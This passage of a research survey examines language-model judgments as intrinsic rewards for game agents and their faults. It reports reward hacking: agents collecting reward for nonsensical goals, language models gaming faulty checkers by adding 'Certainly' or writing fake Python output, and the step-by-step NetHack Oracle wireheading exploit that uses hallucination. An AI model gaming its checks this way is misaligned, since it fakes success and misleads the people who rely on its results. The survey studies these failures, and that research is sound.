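The success checks were not reliable enough for the rest of the cycle. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and their answers matched the generated checks 72.7% of the time. Some of the disagreements may reflect vague task descriptions or human mistakes. But a false success adds a skill to the archive that no agent has, and later tasks may build on it, while a false failure leads the system to revise a task that the agent has already learned. The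 researchers considered using a vision-language model to judge success instead, but found the models available at the time too inaccurate.

The 50 people judged success rather than interest, so the evidence for the interestingness filter comes from comparing the full system with a version without it. The full system produced more varied tasks, according to a measure based on text embeddings. Faldor and colleagues assumed that agents would learn every task, and they ran each method three times. They report *p* < 0.05, but an exact two-sided version of their test can't give a value below 0.1 with that few runs.

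They also trained agents in five runs per method and counted the new tasks that agents learned and that a language model judged interesting. The full system again did better, but this measure favours the full system because a language model had already selected its tasks for interestingness.

### The argument from Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people start to optimise it. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue against writing a formula for interestingness, and cite the failures of novelty bonuses as evidence. They propose using the judgment of a language model trained on human writing instead, because people can recognise an interesting task without being able to define one.

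This doesn't remove the problem, because the model's answers are also a measure. Zhang and colleagues accept that any model of interestingness will show faults once a system optimizes against it, such as when a task generator is fine-tuned to produce whatever the model rates as interesting. They suggest correcting the model regularly with human feedback.

The faults become more serious the more strongly a system optimizes for the model's judgments. In Crafter, GPT-3 only sorts a fixed list, and the agent gets no extra reward when a task counts as interesting, so training doesn't push it to exploit GPT-3's mistakes. OMNI-EPIC optimizes more strongly, since it keeps proposing tasks until one passes the second check, but it doesn't train the generator to pass. Systems like Motif and SENSEI optimize most strongly, because they train an agent to maximize the model's judgments directly. OMNI may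 therefore avoid many of the faults of novelty bonuses because of how it uses the judgments, even if the judgments are no more robust than a formula.

### Comparing models' judgments with people's

Even without optimization, the model's judgments may not match people's. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that agents of this kind take their notion of interestingness from a language model without comparing it with what people select. Several studies have since made such comparisons in mathematics and board games, but not for the tasks that OMNI's agents learn.

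Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, used 121 board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. In one, a player needs four in a row on a 5 × 5 board, and only diagonal rows count. About 20 people rated how much fun each game would be, from 0 to 100, without playing it. Language models rated the same games.

Models that gave a rating immediately matched the human averages poorly. Those that reasoned first did better, but more advanced models were not consistently closer to people. This may be partly because the models considered different things. Nearly all of their written reasoning mentioned how challenging and strategically rich a game was, but GPT-4 mentioned whether it was balanced only 56% of the time. OMNI's prompts also differ in whether the model reasons before answering. GPT-3 had to answer "True" or "False" immediately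 in Crafter, while GPT-4 gave its reasons first in BabyAI and AI2-THOR.

People may judge a new game partly by imagining how it would play out. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), measures from simulated play, such as balance and game length, predicted human ratings of fun better than most language models did. OpenAI's o1 was a partial exception.

Zhang and colleagues expect OMNI to improve as language models improve. But better models may not match people more closely. When Collins and colleagues asked models who would win each game, GPT-5's answers were closer to the mathematically correct ones than those of the earlier o3, but further from the answers people gave.

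Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, found better agreement between models and people on competition mathematics. They asked 63 people with some university mathematics to rate how interesting and difficult they found a selection of problems from a set of 18. Average ratings from 12 language models accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in average human ratings of interest. Ratings from half the people accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other half's ratings, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

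The agreement was weaker in other respects:

- **Spread.** People disagreed about a problem much more than repeated answers from one model did. A mixture of four models came close to the human spread.
- **Difficulty.** Reasoning models gave almost the same ranking for interest as for difficulty, with at least 90% of the variation shared. For people, the average was 47%.
- **Reasons.** Competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad differed widely over which qualities make a problem interesting. Most models gave nearly the same answers each time.

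A filter that confuses interest with difficulty might do little harm in OMNI, because learning progress already steers the agent away from tasks it can't yet learn. The findings on problems written by language models matter more for OMNI-EPIC, which judges tasks it generates itself. The best model's ratings of those problems correlated with human ratings at only 0.34, which was not statistically significant. Models that agreed well with people about human-written problems did not agree with them better about generated ones than other models did. The study was small, so it can't rule out moderate agreement, but it doesn't support assuming that a good judge of human-written tasks will also be a good judge of generated ones.

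Gangloff used mathematicians' choices instead of ratings. Contributors to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, mark the main theorems in each file. Other theorems have names or appear on lists of important results. A language model was given pairs of theorems, only one of which people had singled out in one of these ways. When it saw only the statements, it ranked that theorem higher 76% to 81% of the time. A formula based on simple features, such as the length of the proof and how many earlier results it builds on, did so 78% to 83% of the time. When the model also saw the proofs, it did about as well as the formula on the main theorems and the named theorems, and better on the lists. Combining the model and the formula worked better than either alone.

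The model had more trouble with close variants, the kind of task OMNI is supposed to filter out. Gangloff had a language model write duller versions of 1,467 theorems, for example by weakening them or restricting them to a special case. After he removed the most trivial versions, the judge picked the original from its group 45% of the time, compared with 26% for a random choice. Crafter's numerical repeats resemble the trivial versions he removed, so OMNI's success with them doesn't show that it could handle subtler variations. The main judge was a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024, and a current model might do better.

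### Interesting to people or useful to the agent

Even a perfect model of human interest might choose the wrong tasks for a machine. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, accept that OMNI works in practice, but object that people and current AI systems learn differently and start with different knowledge, so what a person should learn next may not help the agent. They add that a language model has no special insight into what it could learn next, and may be unable to tell promising directions from unpromising ones in areas that people have not explored.

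One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments illustrates this objection. They added synonyms to Crafter's tasks, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms boring, as most people would. But the agent didn't know English, and had to learn separately that each phrase referred to the same task. It learned 307 tasks, barely more than the 302 with learning progress alone, compared with 389 with the oracle. The total rose to 393 when the researchers added to the prompt that the agent did not understand synonyms, an easy fix that depended on their noticing the mismatch.

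Herrmann and Schmidhuber would instead predict future progress from the learner's own history. In their theory, learning means finding shorter descriptions of the data, and the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Their experiments on three simple models of computation support this, but they did not test it on game-playing agents.

A rule like this could make an agent give up too early on tasks that take a long time to show results. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to handle delicate objects but has not yet managed to peel an egg. Its success rate is still zero, so its learning progress is also zero. A language model could judge that the task is worth more attempts because the agent already has related skills.

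In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses its own activities, without a separate filter. The researchers connected a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7 to a body on a simulated island. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored but gave it no task. Each of 13 agents spent 30 hours on the island and stored what it learned in text files, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The agents climbed hills, built towers and tested how far they could throw things. Afterwards they generally did better than inexperienced agents on four set goals, such as building a tall tower. When the researchers deleted an agent's notes on a technique, it did worse on the goal that needed that technique.

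Not all of this time led to new skills. One agent spent its last 15 hours mostly arranging the same few objects into patterns, including stars, a sundial and several constellations. Another spent most of its 30 hours in a similar way and never reached any of the island's raised platforms. This resembles the endless rearranging of silverware that OMNI was designed to prevent. A separate filter might have directed these agents to something more useful, but Cloos and colleagues did not test this. They compared the agents only with others that had no experience of the island.

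## How agents collect the intrinsic reward without the progress it stands for

Training pushes an agent towards whatever earns reward, but a language model's judgment only approximates what helps in a game. An agent may therefore learn to earn a high reward without achieving what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Motif's best-known case, described in the next section, also involves the task reward, but agents can exploit a language-model reward alone.

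### Repeating an easy success

Unlike a novelty bonus, a reward based on a language model's judgment of an event doesn't shrink as the agent repeats the event, because drinking water sounds as sensible the hundredth time as the first. ELLM, Motif and ONI therefore all add a rule that limits the reward for repetition.

As Du and colleagues found, ELLM's agents explore little beyond a few easy goals without the filter that deletes achieved ones.

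Motif's agents failed because Llama 2's judgments reflected the full game of NetHack rather than the agents' limited controls. Llama 2 favoured messages about weapons and armour, since better equipment makes the hero stronger, but agents on the score task had no actions for using such items. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the rule against repetition, the agents got stuck in endless loops, looking for things they couldn't use.

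Zheng and colleagues' simplified ELLM rewards each message for its similarity to a fixed goal. When they removed the rule, its success rate was zero on all three tasks tested, although it had done nearly as well as ONI with the rule.

### Reducing the reward for repeated messages

Motif computes the intrinsic reward for a message *m* as

*r*(*m*) = *s*(*m*) / *N*(*m*)³ if *s*(*m*) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise.

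Here *s*(*m*) is the reward model's standardized score for the message, and *N*(*m*) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, including this time. The threshold ε is the median score, so scores in the lower half become zero. ONI also divides by the cube of the count.

The table shows what an agent earns for a message with a score of 2, with and without this division.

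| Appearance of the message | No division | Divided by *N* | Divided by *N*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3rd | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 10th | 2 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Total for 1,000 appearances | 2,000 | 15 | 2.4 |

With an exponent of 3, the total reward for a message never exceeds 2 × (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …), or about 2.4, however often the message appears. The agent earns 83% of this the first time it sees the message. ELLM's filter is stricter, since a goal earns nothing after its first success. The choice of exponent seems to matter little. Klissarov and colleagues found that Motif did well on the score task with a wide range of exponents and failed only when they removed the count.

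The division also reduces the reward for useful repetition. The second door the hero opens in an episode earns an eighth as much as the first, and the tenth earns a thousandth, even if each leads to a new part of the dungeon. The count resets each episode, so the agent still has a reason to learn to open doors, but little reason to keep opening them in a long episode.

An agent can also earn the full reward again for an event whose message differs slightly. This follows from counting exact messages, though Klissarov and colleagues did not test it. NetHack reports gold with messages such as "$ - 2 gold pieces." and "$ - 3 gold pieces.", and each has its own count. If every such message scores 2, an agent that picks up piles of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 pieces earns a total reward of 10 for 21 pieces of gold, while an agent that picks up five piles of 4 earns about 2.4 for 20 pieces.

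This does little harm in NetHack, where different messages usually describe different events. But if a game included the turn number in every message, no message would repeat and the count would offer no protection. A designer could avoid this by removing numbers from messages before counting them.

The threshold also has a drawback. When the language model rates an event as bad, as with the kicked kitten, the agent receives no reward instead of a penalty. Klissarov and colleagues accept losing some of the meaning in the scores in order to reduce noise. But with penalties, an agent that expected more penalties than rewards from the rest of a game could improve its return by dying early.

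### Nonsensical goals that earn reward

ELLM's filter stops an agent from earning reward twice for the same goal, but the agent can still earn reward once for a worthless goal. In Crafter, 16.4% of the language model's suggestions made little sense, yet they accounted for 32.4% of the goals that earned reward. Du and colleagues also tried a second prompt, with fewer example goals and a long list of instructions, including one not to suggest anything impossible or undesirable. This prompt produced fewer good suggestions, and more than half of the rewards were for nonsensical goals.

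| Kind of goal | Main prompt: suggested | Main prompt: rewarded | Second prompt: suggested | Second prompt: rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Doesn't fit the situation | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Makes little sense | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

Part of the increase occurs because an agent can never achieve an impossible goal, such as "place lava", and can rarely achieve one that doesn't fit the situation, such as drinking water when there is none nearby. The other goals therefore make up a larger share of the rewards than of the suggestions. This alone would have raised the share of nonsense only to about 20% with the main prompt and 37% with the second. The rest of the increase occurs because, with both prompts, a nonsensical suggestion led to a reward about twice as often as a good one.

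Agents likely collect reward for nonsensical goals because these goals are easy to achieve. ELLM counts an action as a success if the agent attempts it in front of the right object. To "mine grass", the agent only has to face some grass and choose that action. The caption comes from the action's name, so it matches the goal exactly even though nothing happens in the game. A good goal, such as making a wooden sword, requires wood and a table first.

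These figures partly reflect the experiment's design. In standard Crafter, a single action does whatever suits the object in front of the player, so an agent can't try to mine grass. Du and colleagues replaced it with specific verb-noun combinations, for a total of 260 actions, to test whether the language model could steer the agent away from useless ones. They also counted attempts as successes. If they had required a change in the inventory or the surroundings, most of the nonsensical actions would probably have earned no reward.

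The nonsensical goals also seem to have done little harm. In a preliminary test, agents trained with the second prompt did about as well in pretraining as those trained with the main one. Each nonsensical goal can earn a reward only once per episode, so an agent may waste a few steps on it and then have to look for something else.

### Captions that match the wrong goal

An agent can also earn reward for a sensible goal that it hasn't achieved. This happened with a captioner trained partly on human descriptions. Its captions were full sentences, such as "You built a sword out of wood", which rarely match a short goal exactly, so Du and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. Captions then began to match goals that only shared a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect" with them.

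The paper measured the system's errors on 27 to 100 examples of each achievement. On average, the system missed 11% of real achievements. The paper gives no average for false rewards but describes their rate as rather high.

The system never recognized when the agent achieved the goal "chop grass", because chopping grass gives the player a sapling and people described that result instead of the action, with captions like "You collected a sapling from the ground". But when the agent chopped a tree, it usually received the reward for chopping grass as well, so this reward taught it to do something else.

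Across three seeds, ELLM agents unlocked fewer achievements with this captioner but still did fairly well. The false rewards may have been tolerable because most of them were for other useful actions. For example, an agent that is rewarded for chopping grass when it chops a tree still learns to chop trees.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces such errors to cosine similarity. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close even though the results are very different. The researchers tested this with models that compare game footage with written instructions. The models gave high scores even when the researchers added "do not" to the instruction, reversed the footage or cut out half of the required steps. Training the models on similar altered examples was not enough to prevent this. SCALAR's reward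 programs avoid this problem by checking the game's variables directly.

Klissarov and colleagues warned that Llama 2's preference for longer messages might make Motif's reward worse. NetHack often combines several events in one message, so an agent could earn more by standing where a lot is happening, even if none of it helps the agent progress. Klissarov and colleagues did not measure the size of this bias or report that any agent exploited it. A designer could check for the bias by having the language model compare short and long descriptions of the same event.

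### Whether false rewards do more harm than missed ones

A reward model can produce false positives, rewarding something that doesn't deserve it, or false negatives, failing to reward something that does. Designers often have to accept more of one to reduce the other. For example, raising the similarity threshold leads to fewer false positives but more false negatives.

Huang and colleagues compared the two in Montezuma's Revenge. They wrote a walkthrough for part of the game and programmed a perfect guide, which rewarded the agent for completing each instruction in order. They then made the guide less accurate, either by giving the agent small rewards for coming near a target or by rewarding it for completing instructions in the wrong order. The last column of the table shows how early and how consistently the agent earned its reward.

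| Training method | Runs that reached the exit | Area under the reward curve |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | – |
| PPO + perfect guide | 100% | 0.287 |
| PPO + RND | 100% | 0.550 |
| PPO + RND + perfect guide | 100% | 0.608 |
| PPO + RND + guide that rewards near misses | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| PPO + RND + guide that ignores the order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Agents using RND did worse with a guide that gave false rewards than with no guide. Agents with the near-miss guide sometimes earned rewards for falling off cliffs, because they fell close enough to a target. Agents with the guide that ignored the order of the instructions kept returning for the reward attached to the last one, "walk left to the door", but couldn't get through the door because they had skipped the instruction to fetch the key.

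Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They base this on the agent with RND and no guide, which they treat as an extreme case of false negatives because it misses every reward the guide could have given. But missing those rewards was harmless only because RND could find the exit without them. With PPO alone, removing the perfect guide lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%. ELLM's missing reward for the wooden pickaxe also shows that false negatives can do harm.

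In another comparison, Huang and colleagues either removed a share of the correct rewards or added small false ones over the same share of the map. The false rewards again did more damage. But the map probably has many more places than there are subgoals, so there were probably more false rewards than missing ones. The researchers also acknowledge that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm, and that rewarding partial success can help exploration.

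Whether a reward counts as false depends on what it is supposed to measure. Motif rewards the agent for opening a door. This would be a false positive if the reward were meant to detect only the staircase, but opening the door helps the agent get there. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of language-model training, classifies errors by how they affect the growth of the true reward during learning. An error's effect also depends on the initial policy and the learning algorithm.

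### Errors an agent can learn to trigger

Most recent research on faulty rewards concerns language models trained on math and coding problems, where a program or another model checks their answers. These experiments are simpler than games because each answer receives one reward, which makes it easier to separate the effects of different errors.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models random errors with two rates. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and *b* the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so the difference is

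*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

The model learns from this difference. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, *J* is 0.5. Swapping the two rates leaves *J* the same, so in this simple account both kinds of error are equally harmful. When *J* is 0, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, and the model has nothing to learn from.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one coding experiment, a model trained without errors scored 20.8. With *J* at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. False positives were somewhat worse, but the difference was small compared with the damage from either kind. In a game, random false positives may also have an effect that this account leaves out, since an agent could collect more of them by making the episode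 last longer.

False positives do far more harm when the learner can trigger them deliberately. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on decimal arithmetic and added specific faults to an otherwise correct checker:

- **Rejecting correct answers in a common format.** The model learned to avoid the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker.
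- **Accepting wrong answers that were close to the correct one.** Within about 50 training steps the checker was accepting almost everything, so the model had little left to learn from and stopped improving.
- **Accepting any answer with the word "Certainly".** The model began its answers with this word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker.
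- **Accepting any answer with the word "python".** The model wrote imitation Python code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The model could add "Certainly" to a correct solution, but with "python" it learned to replace calculation with invented output. It found both loopholes and used them more and more. It had no such reason to keep triggering false negatives, because they earned no reward.

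A game agent could similarly exploit a reward model's systematic errors. If the model overrates messages that are long or contain the word "gold", the agent can learn to produce them, though it can't do this with errors that occur at random. ELLM's nonsensical goals may have done little damage because the agent could earn reward for each one only once per episode.

Gupta and Joshi found that language models used as checkers usually lean towards accepting wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, while a fixed set of rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. Some trained checkers are much stricter. Models that judge video also make both kinds of mistake. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a Google model that gave a robot only 2 out of 5 for opening a drawer, but gave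 full marks when a toy monkey was still hanging above the towel where it belonged.

### Giving each reward only once

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce false positives in a learned guide that compares the agent's recent play with the current instruction. The original version gave partial rewards for partial similarity until they reached a limit. The new version gives a reward of 1 when the similarity passes a high threshold, then moves on to the next instruction. They set the threshold so that the guide would still recognize about 90% of genuine successes.

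They also subtracted from the reward an estimate of how often the guide had recently marked that instruction as completed. If the guide marks "climb the ladder" as completed in 40% of steps, the reward falls from 1 to 0.6. The table shows the scores for their variant of ELLM, which uses the fixed walkthrough instead of goals suggested by a language model. The last two rows add DEIR, a novelty bonus. MiniGrid is a grid world in which the agent must visit objects in a given order.

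| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guide | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| One-time reward | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| One-time reward, reduced if frequent | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| One-time reward, reduced if frequent, with DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |
| DEIR without a guide | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

The one-time reward helped considerably in MiniGrid. Reducing frequent rewards helped further there but hurt in Crafter, where the player has to keep drinking and eating to survive. Motif's count could cause the same problem in any task that requires repetition.

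In the last row, adding the improved guide to DEIR clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge, where the results also varied most between runs. It made almost no difference in MiniGrid, and in Crafter the agents did much better without it. False rewards only partly explain the Crafter result, because the walkthrough led towards a diamond and didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacked.

### Testing the reward as the agent changes

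An imperfect reward doesn't always lead to reward hacking. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents trained only on a vision-language model's judgments also improved on the true reward, which the researchers recorded but did not show them. The true reward stayed below the model's estimate, but it didn't fall as the estimate rose. The researchers limit this finding to their training budget, so longer training might still have led to reward hacking.

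A low initial error rate doesn't rule out agents collecting reward without making progress. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers, because the model learned to produce more of the ones the checker accepted. In tests on recorded play, about 98% of the rewards given by Huang and colleagues' reward model for Crafter were correct. Agents trained with it still did worse than agents trained without it, which the researchers attribute to situations unlike those in the recordings.

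The same checker can also become less reliable as the learner improves. Gupta and Joshi describe one that correctly rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A designer therefore has to keep testing the reward on the agent's latest behaviour. ONI makes this somewhat easier because it keeps collecting labels for new messages, but it never relabels old ones. If the language model wrongly gives a message a favourable label, that label stays in ONI's table for the rest of training.

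## Combining the intrinsic reward with the task reward

Motif's agents generally did best when they received both the language model's reward and the game's own. Klissarov and colleagues combine the two in a weighted sum:

total reward = α₁ × intrinsic reward + α₂ × task reward

Only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best, because doubling both would double every policy's return. Their absolute size can still affect how well PPO learns. The ratio matters most when the two rewards conflict, for example when the hero could either fight another monster or head for the stairs.

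### Choosing the weights

On the score task, both of Motif's weights are 0.1, so one unit of intrinsic reward counts as much as one point of score. Klissarov and colleagues also tried other weights for the score, and the agents scored highest when the two weights were about equal. As the weight on the score rose further, the agents' scores tended to fall, until they did no better than agents trained on the score alone.

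The likely reason is that a heavily weighted score outweighs the reward for fighting, so the agents rush downstairs too early, as they do when trained on the score alone.

On the sparse tasks, a success earns 50 and the task weight is 10. The weight has to be fairly large because success ends the episode, so the agent gives up any intrinsic reward it could still have collected. Suppose it could have collected another 100 units of intrinsic reward, worth 10 after weighting. With a task weight of 0.1, success would add only 5, and the agent would earn more by avoiding the goal.

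Zheng and colleagues use the same task weights in ONI but different intrinsic weights. The last column of the table shows how many units of intrinsic reward equal one success on a sparse task. The units are not quite comparable, because a helpful message earns exactly 1 in ONI's retrieval and classification versions but can earn more in the other two systems.

| System | Task weight | Intrinsic weight | Intrinsic units equal to one success |
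|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 10 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| ONI, retrieval | 10 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| ONI, classification | 10 | 0.4 | 1,250 |
| ONI, ranking | 10 | 0.05 | 10,000 |

Zheng and colleagues found that the retrieval and classification versions worked better with a larger intrinsic weight on sparse tasks and a smaller one on the score task. This makes sense because the intrinsic reward is the agent's only guidance on a sparse task until its first success, while on the score task it competes with a reward the agent can already learn from. The ranking version was less sensitive to the weight.

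Researchers still choose these weights by trial and error. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), a later study that includes NetHack, researchers retrained Motif's reward model with its published code, data and default settings, but tuned the weight on its reward themselves. Testing each new weight in Motif's setup takes a full training run of 2 billion steps. Comparing the runs also requires a reliable measure of success, which the Oracle task didn't provide.

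### The hallucinated Oracle

The agents that passed the Oracle task's test about 30% of the time almost never took the hero past the first level, far above the real Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues looked at how these agents played and found the following strategy:

1. The hero stays near the start and survives for thousands of steps, until a yellow mold, a particular kind of monster, appears.
2. The hero kills the mold and immediately eats its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
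3. The game now displays monsters as characters from other parts of the dungeon, such as a yeti.
4. The hero looks for another monster and stays near it without attacking, even if the monster attacks.
5. The monster's appearance keeps changing. If it looks like the Oracle before the hallucination ends or the hero dies, the environment records a success.

As D'Oro explains in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, the strategy works because the environment tests for success by looking for the Oracle's symbol in a cell near the hero, without checking whether the character shown by that symbol is really the Oracle. D'Oro calls the strategy wireheading, a term for an agent interfering with the signal its reward depends on instead of doing what the designer wanted.

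This strategy did not come from Llama 2, which had only compared pairs of messages before the agents started training. In a comment on *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, based on a conversation with the author, a reader likewise wrote that reinforcement learning found the strategy and that the intrinsic reward made the agent capable enough to carry it out.

Motif's reward encourages several of the steps, such as killing monsters and surviving. Messages offering a corpse to eat, such as "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?", were also among the most preferred. An agent that often killed monsters and ate them would sometimes have hallucinated by accident. Motif's recorded games include "Everything looks SO boring now.", the message NetHack displays when a hallucination ends, so the earlier agents that played those games had already hallucinated.

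If a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle during one of these accidents, the agent would have received the task reward, and PPO would then have reinforced the actions that led to that reward. The task reward must also have taught the agent not to attack the second monster, because the intrinsic reward favours killing it.

Agents trained on the task reward alone did not find the exploit, because they never had a success to learn from.

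### How much a success is worth

With Motif's published weights, passing the test adds 50 × 10 = 500 to the return, while one unit of intrinsic reward adds 0.1. One success therefore adds as much as 5,000 units of intrinsic reward. The training program also multiplies the total by 0.1, which doesn't change the ratio.

No agent could plausibly collect that much intrinsic reward in one episode. Motif's rule against repetition limits the total reward from a message with a score of 2 to about 2.4 units. An agent would need more than 2,000 different messages of this kind to match the reward for one success.

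A limit on large rewards could reduce the ratio. Klissarov and colleagues' published training command doesn't set a limit, but it runs on *Sample Factory*, a reinforcement learning library that uses defaults for any missing settings. If a default limited each scaled reward to 10, for example, a success would count as 10 instead of 50 and outweigh 1,000 units instead of 5,000. It would still be worth far more than ordinary play.

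The distance to a success matters more than such a limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain success more than about 850 steps away is worth less than a single unit of intrinsic reward now. The intrinsic reward would therefore determine most of the agent's behaviour during the long wait for a mold, until success was close enough for the task reward to outweigh it. The real Oracle is several levels down, so the task reward would give an agent on the first level little incentive to start the journey.

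A simplified example with three policies and no discounting shows why the agent would prefer to hallucinate. The success rates and intrinsic rewards are invented for illustration, and only the 30% figure resembles a measured result.

| Policy | Passes the test | Intrinsic units per episode | Task part of return | Intrinsic part of return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play, ignoring the Oracle | 0% | 200 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
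| Honest descent to the Oracle | 5% | 180 | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| Hallucination | 30% | 100 | 150 | 10 | 160 |

Hallucination wins easily. The honest policy would have to find the real Oracle in more than 28% of episodes to do better.

Lowering the task weight doesn't solve the problem in this example, because the honest policy doesn't have the highest return at any weight. Ordinary play has the highest return at weights below about 0.67, and hallucination does at larger weights. If the honest policy earned 190 intrinsic units instead of 180, it would have the highest return, but only at weights between 0.4 and 0.72. A designer could find such a narrow range only by training agents at many weights and checking how each one passed the test.

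### A different prompt and a corrected test

Klissarov and colleagues also trained agents with a reworded prompt for Llama 2. They kept the hint about raising the score, but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the model for the obvious effect of each one, and told it to comment on its uncertainty. They also asked which message was most likely to show improvement with respect to the goal, instead of which was most likely to make progress towards it.

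With this prompt, the agents learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. On the score task, the new wording made no significant difference, whether the agents received both rewards or only the intrinsic one.

Klissarov and colleagues attribute the contrast to the narrower definition of success on the Oracle task. An agent can raise its score in many ways, so small changes in the intrinsic reward have little effect on the total. On the Oracle task, an agent may settle on whichever strategy first brings it the large task reward. A slightly different intrinsic reward for stairs or corpses could then change which strategy it learns.

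They tested only one alternative wording, so it isn't clear which change mattered or how often another prompt would lead to the exploit. Rewording the prompt also didn't fix the faulty test, so an agent that had learned to look for the real Oracle could still switch to hallucinating if it discovered that this worked better.

Correcting the test is a more direct solution. Klissarov and colleagues created a version of the task called "oracle-sober", in which the hero must be next to the Oracle and not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still succeeded, though less often than on the original task. Agents trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward did slightly better than those trained with the other methods. The researchers suggest that mentioning the Oracle in the prompt could improve the success rate, since the Oracle appears in only one of the dungeon's two branches.

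This result shows that Motif can help agents with the intended task. But the original 30% doesn't measure that ability, and other results on the original task are similarly hard to interpret. For example, agents passed the test more consistently with the largest version of Llama 2 than with the smaller ones, but the larger model's reward may have made them better at either finding the Oracle or exploiting the test.

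Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that agents could exploit the original task, but kept it in their experiments with ONI because it was still difficult. Their agents could also drink potions, some of which cause hallucinations in NetHack, and this may have given them another way to pass the faulty test. Their results for the task don't distinguish between real and hallucinated Oracles.

### Whether the combination was at fault

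Klissarov and colleagues call the exploit misalignment by composition, which occurs when rewards that each produce aligned behaviour on their own produce misaligned behaviour when an agent optimizes them together. The Oracle task would be a clear example only if both rewards were acceptable when used alone.

The evidence for the intrinsic reward is fairly good. Agents trained on it alone mostly played in ways that matched human intuition, though they sometimes killed their pets.

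The evidence for the task reward is much weaker. D'Oro describes agents trained on the task reward alone as aligned but incompetent. However, these agents learned nothing, so they don't show whether a competent agent would exploit the same reward.

This suggests that the success test was always faulty and that the intrinsic reward gave agents the skills to reach the fault. This explanation leads to different predictions from the first one.

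| Experiment | If combining two acceptable rewards caused the exploit | If the success test was always faulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the test but keep both rewards | The combination may produce another kind of misbehaviour | The exploit stops working, and agents must find the real Oracle | Agents succeeded on the corrected task, but less often |
| Train an agent on both rewards, then continue with the task reward alone | The agent gives up the exploit, since the rewards are no longer combined | The agent keeps hallucinating if this is its most successful strategy | Not reported |
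| Teach an agent to play well from human games, then train it on the task reward alone | The agent looks for the real Oracle | The agent may learn to hallucinate | Not reported |

The one available result fits the faulty-test explanation better but doesn't rule out the other, because correcting the test also changed one of the rewards in the combination. The two experiments that haven't been run would distinguish between the explanations more clearly.

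Two rewards that are acceptable separately can, in principle, lead to harmful behavior when added together. Suppose policy A earns 10 from the first reward and 0 from the second, policy B earns 0 from the first and 10 from the second, and policy C earns 8 from each. An agent trained on the first reward chooses A and one trained on the second chooses B, but an agent trained on the sum chooses C, which earns 16. If only C is harmful, the harm results from combining the rewards, regardless of how skilled the agents are.

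The Oracle task doesn't seem to follow this pattern. Hallucination probably earned these agents more task reward than the honest strategy they could learn, since they succeeded less often on the corrected task. So the task reward alone would have favoured hallucination in an agent that could do both. If a better player found the real Oracle more reliably, the fault in the test might never show. MaestroMotif's agents later reached the Oracle's level in 29% of attempts, though in a different experiment.

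The warning behind the term holds under either explanation. Someone who trained an agent on each reward separately would have seen no wireheading. D'Oro points out that the language model's reward made agents more generally capable, which gave them more ways to exploit the task reward. A reward that is safe for a weak agent may need retesting whenever another reward, a better algorithm or longer training makes the agent more capable.

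D'Oro suspects that chat models, whose training often combines several rewards that may conflict, could have similar problems, but gives no example. When Huang and colleagues combined guides with RND, faulty guides harmed the results but a perfect guide improved them, so the harm also came from a fault in one of the rewards.

### Potential-based shaping

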